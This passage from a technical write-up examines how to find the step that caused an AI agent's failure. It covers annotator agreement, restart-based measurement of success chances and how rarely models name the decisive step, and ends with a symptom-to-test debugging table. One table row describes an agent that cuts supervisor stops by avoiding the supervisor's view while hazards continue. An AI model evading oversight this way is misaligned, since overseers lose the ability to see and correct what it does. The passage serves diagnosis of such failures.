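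People don't always agree on which step to blame either. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 between two annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), kappa was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer programming tasks, but the programming figure covers only runs on which at least two of three annotators agreed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 0.64 on a similar scale before the annotators discussed their answers. In and colleagues found that experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases, often because they disagreed about how the task should have been done. They argue that a benchmark with a single right answer marks reasonable answers as wrong.

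Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that they found the cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a programming agent many times from intermediate points of 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each point. The decisive step is the one where that chance drops most. In one run, it fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program.

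Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same runs, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66 percent of the steps they blamed, the measured chance of success didn't drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator reported one in 1 of the 10, but named the decisive step in 2 of 30 failed runs.

These figures probably make the readers look somewhat worse than they are. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, so there was no single step to find. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it recovered the exact step only 28 percent of the time. The measurements at the blamed steps are more direct, but many used only 16 restarts on each side. With so few restarts, a real drop of ten points could look like no drop at least a quarter of the time.

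The measured values were still useful. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting when the measurements favoured it would raise success from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at the step a model blamed would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent if it had carried on. Checking a model's suggestion first hardly reduced the number of restarts needed to find where the chance of success dropped. A developer who can restart the agent should therefore start with evenly spaced checkpoints and search where that chance falls.

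### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent brakes less beside the verge | Blame fell on the response to the mistake | Replay with the braking replaced |
| Blame moves later when feedback does | The delay setting is wrong or has no effect | Raise the setting by the added delay and retrain |
| Actions in test states change with the assumed delay | The mistake and the response rarely occur apart | Add episodes that contain only one of them, then vary the delay again |
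| Learned costs are nearly even | The verdicts are too few or the episodes too similar | Plant mistakes and measure the ratio around them |
| Costs peak at the violation, but the agent still causes it | The learner found the visible harm and missed its cause | Replace actions at earlier steps |
| An unedited replay differs from the original | The snapshot leaves out part of the state | Restore the random-number stream and replay again |
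| Stops fall, but an independent sensor records as many hazards | The agent avoids the supervisor's view | Count hazards with the stop button disconnected |
| Reviewers blame different steps | Several steps contributed, or reviewers disagree about the right approach | Restart from evenly spaced checkpoints |
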